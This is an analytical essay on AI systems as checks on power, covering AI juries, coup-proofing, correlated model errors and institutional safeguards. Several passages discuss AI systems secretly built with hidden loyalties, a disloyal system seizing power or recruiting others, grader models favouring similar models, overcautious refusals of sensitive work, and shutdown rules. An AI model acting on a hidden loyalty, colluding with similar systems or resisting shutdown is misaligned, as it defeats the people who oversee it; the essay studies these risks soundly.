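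Panels of models could replace jurors altogether. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock robbery trial that the University of North Carolina staged in October 2025 with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. ChatGPT initially leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After discussion, all three voted to acquit. In the real case on which the script was based, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeals court had upheld the conviction. One mock trial can't show whether the models or the judge got it right. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the mock trial, opposes AI jurors but notes that most American defendants accept a plea bargain instead of going to trial, so the alternative to an AI jury is often no jury.

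Three models that agree may provide little more evidence than one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models judging short passages of text provided only as much evidence as about 2.2 independent votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases. Models that hardly ever disagree on hard cases may therefore be making the same mistakes, and the votes alone don't show whether a unanimous panel is right.

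Human jurors who think a law or prosecution is unjust can also acquit someone who has clearly broken the law, a power called jury nullification. Eisha Jain, a law professor who watched the mock trial, doubted that AI models would recognise this as an option. The trial did not test whether they would. Developers could presumably train a model to consider nullification, but they would then also influence which laws it disregarded.

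A model has no career or family for a ruler to threaten, but it lacks most of a juror's protections. Drawing lots among copies of one model changes nothing. Prosecutors with access to the same model could test a case on it privately and bring charges only when they expected to win. If a model acquitted someone the government wanted in prison, the government could press its developer to retrain it before the next trial. The rule from *Bushel's Case*, that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict, would not prevent this.

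## Rulers who divide their own security forces

Juries and life tenure for judges restrain rulers, who have often tried to weaken them, but rulers often make their armed forces independent of one another on purpose. A ruler who fears a coup, an illegal seizure of power by soldiers or other insiders, doesn't want any one general to control all the troops near the palace. So he sets up a presidential guard, a militia or several intelligence services that can watch the army and, if necessary, fight it. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, one kind of coup-proofing.

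### Guards, militias and rival spies

Arab states went through 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. By his count, Syria alone had 15 successful coups up to 1970. Hafez al-Asad led the last of these and then ruled until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979, survived two disastrous wars and fell only when the United States invaded in 2003. All three countries had large forces outside the regular army in 1998:

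| Country | Regular ground forces | Main parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9 brigades | National Guard: 8 brigades |
| Iraq | 18 divisions | Republican Guard: 6 divisions; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades |
| Syria | 9 divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; Special Forces: 1 division |

A parallel force needs to be able to defeat only the army units that could reach the palace. According to Quinlivan, it needs heavy weapons and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry. It also recruits separately. Saudi Arabia's National Guard draws on the tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929, while the army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a region he conquered. The government stationed the army near the borders, with National Guard garrisons between it and the capital. Parallel forces are often better paid too. When Asad lost confidence in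 one of his, he cut its soldiers' pay to the army's level.

In June 1973, Iraq's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the country's leaders. They learned the danger of having a single security chief and created several agencies with overlapping duties. Quinlivan compares the agencies to sellers in a market with one demanding buyer, the ruler. If one agency overlooks a plot, a rival may report the plot to him. The agencies are partly independent of one another but not of the ruler.

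### Whom the rivalry protects

Asad fell ill in late 1983 and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to take his place. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. On 26 February 1984 the Special Forces and the Republican Guard took up positions in the capital to block him, and on 30 March Rifaat ordered his own troops in. Religious leaders of one group within the Alawites, the minority to which the Asads belonged, reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother, and later went into exile.

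Two years earlier, the Defence Companies and the Special Forces had both helped crush an uprising in the city of Hama, where troops killed thousands of people. Their rivalry protected the president from a coup, but it did not protect the people of Hama, because both forces wanted the regime to survive. Their members also had good reason to fear what would happen if it fell. Quinlivan cites the capture of a prison in Iraq by Kurdish rebels, which none of the 300 secret policemen and guards holding it survived.

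Rivalry can even make citizens less safe. Five independent checks protect people well if any one of them can stop an abuse, but five independent security services endanger people if any one of them can commit it. If each service would arrest a particular innocent person with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

Divided forces sometimes help the public by accident. President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines had several competing services. In February 1986, after he rigged an election, his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the head of the Constabulary, Fidel Ramos, turned against him. Huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them, and Marcos fled three days later. Enrile and Ramos had both helped him run martial law for years, and Enrile had been planning a coup.

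### Whether counterbalancing works

Quinlivan's three regimes had all survived, so they can't show how often rulers divided their forces and fell anyway. The political scientist Erica De Bruin set out to include those failures in her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

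*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that counterbalancing made coups less likely to succeed but did not reduce the number of attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Whether the ruler gains depends on which effect is larger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, which is close to the historical average. His yearly risk of being overthrown in a coup is 5%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 20% in its first year, his risk that year is 6%. It drops to 3% only if the chance of an attempt returns to 10%. A ruler might therefore hesitate to create a force that would make him safer in the long run.

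De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 failed and four successful. Counterbalancing might make a coup hard to plan, because commanders of separate forces rarely meet. Or it might give some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters, because a new military government may demote or disband its predecessor's guard, and the guard can't rely on a promise that it won't. The second explanation fitted the cases much better, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Guards may also help by staying close to the ruler. Matthews (2025) found in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* that plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard, and that coups succeeded more often when plotters captured the leader.

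When some soldiers resist, a coup can turn into a civil war. Plotters in the Dominican Republic took power without bloodshed in 1963, but a coup there two years later led to a civil war. Most coup attempts don't lead to war, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight raises the risk.

The type of force seems to matter too. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keïta of Mali created a militia, and the army overthrew him in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana also fell to a coup, although he had created a presidential guard. De Bruin accepts that she can't rule out the reverse direction of cause, because a ruler may set up a new force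 after hearing that officers are plotting.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found almost the reverse of De Bruin's pattern. In their data for 1975 to 1999, counterbalancing affected whether coups were attempted but not whether they succeeded. The risk of an attempt was lowest with about two equally strong forces and could rise again with more. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) concluded that counterbalancing works, but Sudduth (2016) points out in *Coup-proofing and civil war* that this depends on the measure. Paramilitary forces that were larger relative to the army were associated with fewer attempts and fewer successes, while the number of separate military organisations had no effect.

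The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. In that research, he, Gassebner and another colleague tested 66 proposed causes of coups across 164 countries. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* reports that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer after 1950, but rulers remained at high risk of eventually falling to one. A divided army probably makes a coup harder to complete, but it is still unsettled whether it discourages soldiers from trying.

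### Weaker armies and more violent police

A ruler who divides his forces usually weakens his army. He promotes loyal officers over able ones, rotates commanders before their troops grow attached to them, and keeps units from training together. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, and argues that regimes under serious threat of a coup waste much of their military strength in this way. Pilster and Böhmelt's *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011) found that attackers that had coup-proofed more than their opponents lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed.

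Rulers can reverse some of this damage when a foreign enemy frightens them more than their own generals do. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the Iraqi army's improvement late in its war with Iran to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. The Republican Guard grew from about seven brigades in 1986 to 28. Saddam could no longer fill it from his home town of Tikrit, so he transferred capable officers into it and drafted students. He still kept a division near Baghdad during the later war over Kuwait.

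Coup-proofing also harms civilians. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens argues that a ruler has to choose which threat to prepare for. He needs several competing agencies staffed from a narrow, trusted group to guard against a coup, but one co-ordinated agency staffed from the whole society to guard against a popular uprising. Competing agencies don't share what they know, and agents from a narrow group have few contacts outside it, so they often can't tell who is a dissident and hurt more people. They also have an incentive to impress the ruler by being harsh.

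Greitens found that violence fell in Taiwan in the 1950s, where one bureau came to co-ordinate the security services, and rose in the Philippines under Marcos, where no agency did. Violence also fell over time in Chile, which had competing services until 1977 and a single lead agency afterwards, but by then the regime had already crushed much of the opposition. Mehrl and Choulis (2023) found in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression* that, across non-democratic countries since the Second World War, secret police were associated with more physical repression only where they had rival agencies.

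Citizens were not necessarily freer where security forces were less violent. East Germany's unified secret police, the Stasi, had one officer or informant for every 67 people, compared with one internal security agent for every 1,120 in the Philippines. Greitens said in the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A* that citizens under systems like East Germany's lose their privacy but are less likely to be killed.

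The choice Greitens describes may be less stark than she suggests. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*, a discussion of her book (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), reviewer Risa Brooks points out that Hosni Mubarak of Egypt avoided a coup for three decades through a bargain with the military, without splitting his forces. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe relied on party supervision and a professional army instead. Joseph Wright, another reviewer, notes that nearly all of Greitens's main cases later became democracies peacefully, unlike most dictatorships.

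### One obedient system

Rulers accept a weaker army and clumsier police because they can't trust their soldiers. If AI systems could replace most soldiers and agents and would reliably obey the ruler, he would have much less reason to keep rival forces. He could let all his units train and share information. He would also escape Greitens's dilemma, since a single system could watch the whole population as closely as the Stasi did without giving a security chief the means to overthrow him.

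Machines would also let a ruler recruit from a smaller group. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined Syria's security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 people for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has about two police officers per 1,000, while Northern Ireland during its conflict needed as many as 20 police and soldiers. Saddam's own tribe made up only 0.1% of Iraqis, so by the same method it could have supplied about 0.14 per 1,000. He had to bring in other groups, each with its own loyalties, but a ruler whose relatives could run an automated force would not need to.

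In a country like that, an official like Ramos would have no Constabulary to bring over to the crowd's side, and dissident officers elsewhere in the government would have no armed unit to shelter them.

### Several systems that watch one another

The argument for a single system holds only if the ruler knows whom the system obeys. The people who build, update and operate it could give it hidden instructions, and so could a foreign government that broke into it. Whoever administered the only system would be in the position Kzar held in 1973. A ruler who worried about this might buy systems from rival companies, put them under separate commanders and have each monitor the others.

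Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having secretly made its system disloyal. With one system, the ruler's risk of being overthrown is 5%. With two independent suppliers, it falls to 0.05^2 = 0.25% if a loyal system can always stop a disloyal one. But if either system could overthrow him before the other reacted, his risk would rise to 1 − 0.95^2 ≈ 9.8%. So the second system has to be strong enough to block the first, as Quinlivan says of parallel armies. If one company's models were far ahead of all the others, a weaker rival's system might not be able to block them.

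A ruler who could inspect an AI system and prove it was loyal would gain little from a second one. Building the system in a state laboratory might reassure him about private suppliers, but he would still have to trust the laboratory's staff. A dangerous foreign enemy would push him towards one well-co-ordinated force, as Iran pushed Saddam. He is likely to use several systems anyway if he depends on private or foreign companies, can't check their work and has several capable suppliers to choose from. Since nobody can yet reliably rule out a hidden loyalty in a large AI model, a cautious ruler today would have good reason to use more than one.

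Rival AI systems might still not behave like rival guards. In De Bruin's cases, guards fought coups largely because they expected to lose their positions under a new government. An AI system has no position to lose, so it would resist a coup only if someone had designed it to. Its supplier could lose its contract under a new government, and so may have a reason to build in that resistance. But if the ruler writes the instructions for every system, the systems will protect him from his suppliers and commanders, and give citizens no more protection than Syria's divided forces gave the people of Hama.

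The United States already buys military AI from several companies, mainly to keep them competing and to avoid depending on any one. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts were for general-purpose models that can help with office work, analysis and planning, not for robot soldiers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced the same day that it would supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits.

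The government could more easily do without the supplier that had refused because it had others. If a ruler needs only one system that will comply, each additional supplier gives him another chance, just as another grand jury does for a prosecutor. If four suppliers each independently refuse an abusive order with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Having several systems would restrain him only if he needed all of them to carry out the order, or if one that refused could also stop the others.

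## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

The US Defense Department can switch between AI suppliers, but having several suppliers protects a country from a shared mistake only if their models fail on different occasions. Copies of one model offer almost no protection, because they share all its lasting faults.

Versions of a model from one developer usually share much of their training data and the company's rules on what to refuse. A fault can appear or disappear between versions, as one did between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but retraining on the same data does little to fill a gap in that data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows this for simple classifiers. Suppose one case in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, and a developer trains on 10,000 cases drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no such case, and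 five models trained on that data might then all fail on cases of that kind. If each model had its own random sample of 10,000 cases, the chance that all five samples lacked the unusual kind would be less than 1%.

Different developers have separate staff and rules, but the big ones all train their models on large parts of the public internet. Even if they shared no data, their models could still make the same mistakes.

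### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate teams are not enough. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given case. On that one case, two separately written programs do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². But some cases are harder than others, and averaging over all of them gives

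P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose that one case in ten is hard, with θ = 0.5, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.05, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, of which 0.0025 is the square of the average and 0.0225 is the variance of θ. Once one program has failed, the case must be hard, so the other fails half the time. Five programs all fail with probability 0.003, which is 10,000 times the figure for independent programs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if every case is equally hard.

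This common cause can operate without bribery, shared code or contact between the teams. It is also worse for checks on power than for ordinary software, which meets its cases more or less at random, because a ruler can choose his case. If he can tell which tenth of possible pretexts is hard to see through and picks one of those, both programs in the example fail 25% of the time.

The result assumes that all the teams find the same cases hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a later model in which teams must use different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the second program's hard cases were a different tenth of cases from the first's, the two would never fail together, which is better than independence. Soldiers, judges and reporters come closer to this than a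 group of judges does, because their duties give them different questions to answer.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separate teams fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing their work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. If a program passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

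The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many programmers misunderstood the same things. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half the faults affected at least two programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

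Knight and Leveson warned that other problems might give different results, and the programs they studied were short. But the programmers were all human, which shows that people working separately can still make the same mistakes. Several AI models could fail together fairly often and still be no worse than the staff they replace.

Independence is also hard to establish for rare events. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming it for software that must almost never fail. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests, but attempts to close a parliament are too rare to observe in such numbers.

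### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest measurements of shared mistakes among language models use exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,000 harder questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

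Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by two to seven percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies. A government that buys models from two companies may therefore get nearly the same mistakes from both. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

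Courts and auditors often face yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same, so it matters more how often both are wrong on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an earlier score that compares two models with independent ones of equal accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

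Here agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree in 82% of cases, because both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. If they actually agree in 91%, the score is 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refined the score to separate different wrong answers and to use each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models were more alike. These models are old, and if the trend has continued, today's models are more alike than they were.

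An AI system may also favour similar systems when it checks their work. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model was more accurate. An auditor's model that resembled the ministry's might therefore pass the ministry's mistakes.

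Kim and colleagues simulated how this affects people who apply to many institutions. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each employer had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so it was no mistake for every employer to reject them. But 20 public offices might similarly all reject a person whose complaint is sound but hard to recognise.

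Different models still get different questions right. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, compared 21 models on 16 sets of tests and found that someone who always knew which answer to trust would beat the best single model. The differences also depend on more than which company made the model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, leading models fell into two groups, those built for step-by-step reasoning and those built for conversation. Choices made by models in different groups usually had a correlation of about 0.6 or less.

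### Shared forecasts and false reports

Officials who judge whether a threat is real are often making a forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated jurors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

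That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who give every event a 60% chance will therefore make identical errors, even if nobody could have made a better forecast. The human range also comes from other research, so the people did not answer the same questions as the models.

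Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had passed to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts. But they also moved towards the correct answers, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Officials with less expertise might rely on a model more.

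People's errors already resembled the models' before ChatGPT launched. Across five subject areas, the pattern of human bias correlated with the models' at 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 afterwards. Five data points are too few to prove much, but Spiro suggests the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, a human judge and an AI adviser may both be wrong about the same case even if neither has influenced the other.

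False information can do more damage than a built-in bias. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models traded a share in 64 situations. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, but having the same developer made no significant difference. The paper then simulated a market in which every AI trader used the same model. With ordinary commentary, the traders always moved the price towards the share's true value. When they all read eight comments saying the official estimate of this value was 25–30% too high, only 42% to 68% of their orders went the right way, depending on the model.

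The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so some of this was just following instructions, and the simulation had no human traders for comparison. But a ruler might do something similar by planting a false report of a coup plot in the databases that courts, police and newsrooms all consult, where different models would all read it.

### Hard questions or similar models

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that most of the apparent similarity between models can disappear when researchers measure it differently. When they reanalysed the two sets of exam questions that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for some questions being harder than others, much of the extra agreement vanished, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. The models had often agreed because they all got easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

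But their second experiment showed that this method can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the method treated every question they all failed as hard. Adding other companies' models showed that some of those questions were not hard for every model, and the OpenAI models then looked alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

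The dispute has limited importance for checks on power, because a ruler gains from a joint failure whatever caused it. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, controlling for how hard each case is would remove all the correlation between the two programs, yet they would still fail together ten times as often as independent programs. The cause does affect what would help. If models fail because they resemble one another, a model less like the others might catch what they miss. If the case is hard for any model, adding one from another supplier will help little, and adding people will help more only if they find different cases hard.

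### Refusals and political judgement

An order to arrest an opposition leader calls for a judgement about whether to obey, unlike an exam question, which has a right answer. Few studies measure how often models from different developers comply with the same abusive order. Most studies compare overall refusal rates, which show how often each model refuses but not whether the models refuse the same requests.

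*PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests that would shift power from some people to others. On average, they refused 23.6% of requests to help with a power grab, and they were more reluctant when a whole society would lose power. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% for one model to 35.2% for another. A ruler who needed only one model would choose the one that refused least. If he needed both of these models to comply with the same request, he would succeed about 64% of the time. Whether they refused independently would make little difference, because one of them hardly ever refuses.

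The developer seems to affect refusals more than factual mistakes. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on requests about biological research and found that refusal rates differed mainly by whether Anthropic had made the model. On borderline requests, the rates for Anthropic's models and the others differed by 77 percentage points. The other 14 models varied greatly but did not cluster by company. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) put 60 models in conversations where a user pushed them to give way. Whether a model warned the user, named the user's feelings or offered an alternative depended on its developer. Institutions that buy from different developers may therefore get more variety in what their models refuse than in their factual errors. Using several versions from one developer offers less variety, since a change in company policy could alter them all.

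Models from different developers share some attitudes. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models from seven families for help getting around rules that were absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75% of the requests. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule, but they still declined to help. Chile's judges under Pinochet also tended to leave it to others to decide whether a rule was just. If three models each refused 75% of such requests independently, a citizen who tried all three would get no help 42% of the time. If all three refused the same requests, that would rise to 75%.

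There is even less evidence on political judgement. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models from Google, Meta and Cohere sorted about 22,900 texts by whether they were for, against or neutral on a political question. Each pair of models agreed on 61% to 72% of the texts. On a five-point scale, they gave the same score 49% to 63% of the time.

People may agree less, at least on harder questions. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), four graduate students rated 20 proposals to restrict rights, some of them during emergencies, on a five-point scale. Pairs of students gave the same rating only 21% of the time, about what random choice would produce. Four students are a tiny sample, and their task differed from that of the models that sorted political texts, so we can't conclude from the two results that AI models agree more than people do. The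 study also asked eleven models for written answers. Seven supported restrictions more than the students did, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet supported them less. A government seeking approval for emergency powers could probably get it from several of these developers' models, but not from all of them.

### The case for a single algorithm

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where one algorithm makes every decision of a certain kind. Critics worry that if all employers use the same hiring algorithm, anyone it rejects will never find work. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) extends this worry to courts, where many judges could repeat the same misreading and turn it into precedent.

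Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing one algorithm is less dangerous than critics suppose. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, and the runner-up for one job may get the next. They also argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that several algorithms can hold more information than one, but think a single system combining them all could do at least as well, if anyone could build it.

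The argument about jobs doesn't carry over to checks on power, because the number of refusals they can make isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan agree that if every employer hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a variety of algorithms would give each person a better chance of work, but they object that hiring this way assumes extra jobs. Lending may come closer to the threshold case, since a bank can often lend to everyone who qualifies. Checks on power fit it well, because a judge, an auditor and an editor can each act whenever an abuse looks serious enough, no matter how many of the others do.

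Their point about inspection applies better here. Experts could examine one model that decides pension claims more thoroughly than five. Separate checks also block more lawful orders. If five independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of lawful orders, together they block 23%, compared with 5% if all five use one model. That is a large loss for routine payments but may be acceptable for an order to close a parliament.

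A combined system could in principle block an order whenever any of its models rejected it. It would stop as many abuses as separate checks would, until someone changed that rule or removed the model that kept rejecting orders. Hedden and Raghavan also consider applicants who learn to game a shared algorithm, and find that arguments about how much influence people have over their results point both ways. A successful applicant gets only one job, whereas a ruler who finds a pretext that works on a shared model gets past every institution that uses it.

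## Ways to keep AI-staffed institutions independent of one another

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI model to decide claims, an auditor uses one to look for wrongful refusals, and an appeal court uses one to check evidence and draft rulings. The government wants to punish districts that voted for the opposition, so it gives the agency a forged report of widespread fraud there. If all three institutions use the same model, a forgery that fools the agency will probably fool the auditor and the court too. Proposals for preventing this range from buying different models to keeping people in a few important posts. Most of the evidence comes from tests of single models or from older computer systems, because few governments have automated enough of their work to test the proposals.

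### Different suppliers

Courts and armies used to recruit their staff separately, and buying their AI separately could partly replace this. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a developer that had built a hidden loyalty into its models would control only some of the government's systems.

Institutions that buy AI from different vendors may still not be independent. Forethought points out that military systems built by several organisations could all fail together if those organisations rely on one developer's AI. Likewise, the agency, the auditor and the court might buy software from three different companies whose products all run the same model. Purchasing rules would have to cover that underlying model, and preferably any model that helped to train or test it.

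There are also few developers to choose from. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, counted three or four leading companies in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, and said the cost of building such models makes it hard to have many more. One government may be able to influence every developer in its country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears (2026)*, which studies censorship and AI models, observes that a state may tolerate some criticism because the state learns from it, while a developer that leaves banned content available risks breaking the rules. Competing developers under the same law might therefore all block more than the state would.

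Buying abroad avoids this pressure but exposes the buyer to a foreign government. It may also add less variety than expected. *PowerBench* compared 12 American and 12 Chinese models and found no clear difference in how often they refused requests to shift power, although the estimate was imprecise. Both groups were also biased the same way about whether the United States should gain or lose power. However, models were more reluctant to help with a power grab when an AI agent asked than when a person did. That reluctance might be useful if a disloyal system tried to recruit the others.

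Choosing the most cautious supplier has a drawback. In the same tests, models that often refused to help with power grabs also tended to refuse other sensitive requests that would not have shifted anyone's power. A court that bought such a model might find that it refused to summarise the evidence in a murder trial.

### Models that each institution adapts and updates

Judges and soldiers also differ because their institutions train them differently. A court could train its own model or, more cheaply, adapt a supplier's, using past judgments and judges' ratings of draft answers. An auditor could use its own past investigations. Each institution would keep a copy of its model and install an update only after testing it on old cases, including some that the government had lost. A minister or supplier could then no longer change every institution's model overnight.

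An institution can teach a model its own values only if the institution has different answers to choose between. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries which answers they preferred to everyday questions. Preferences varied widely within every country. Some people preferred answers that stressed religion and tradition, and others preferred secular ones. The researchers then asked 21 AI models similar questions in English. The models nearly always gave secular answers that emphasised personal freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

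Developers usually adapt a model by having people choose between several of its answers. If all the answers express the same values, people's choices reveal little about their other values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. When they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, this rose to 60%. The common methods of adapting models then worked much better, and answers from one model prompted this way were more useful than ordinary answers from all 21 models.

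A court that wanted to make its model more sceptical of official evidence should therefore show its judges drafts with substantially different assessments of that evidence. The study covered values in ordinary conversation, so the method has yet to be tested on legal judgement. Adapting a model may also leave its original faults in place, particularly those that nobody in the court knows about.

Few courts employ engineers who can judge an update. Several courts might hire the same contractor to do this, and that contractor would then have the power the courts had taken from the supplier. A court that delays updates for too long will also have security holes that other users have already fixed.

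### A model specification for each institution

A model specification is a developer's written rules for how an AI model should behave, including what it should refuse. If each institution had its own specification, its model could have duties like those that once came with a profession. A court's model would answer to the law, and an auditor's model would answer to the legislature.

The big developers already publish such rules, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its own, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

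| Document | Response to an abusive instruction | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude may refuse openly, even if the instruction comes from Anthropic | Claude must not undermine a legitimate decision to shut it down |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's fixed rules override the instructions of businesses and users | The model must not try to evade shutdown |
| Microsoft's draft | The model must fail a task rather than work around the rules | The model must accept shutdown |

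Anthropic's document comes closest to addressing checks on power, because under it Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, as a soldier or official might have refused. Microsoft's rule would be useful when existing rules already forbid the abuse, but it gives less protection against a minister who can rewrite them. For example, a model told to get round a court order would have to stop, provided the order counted as one of its rules.

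All three companies require a model to accept shutdown, which is sensible while nobody can be sure what a model will do. But a ruler who controls shutdown can also remove a system that refuses him, much as he might dismiss a judge. Carlsmith points out that the person who can fire an employee need not be the one who gives the employee instructions. Judges could therefore instruct a court's system while a separate judicial council held the power to shut it down. An all-party committee could hold that power over the auditor's system.

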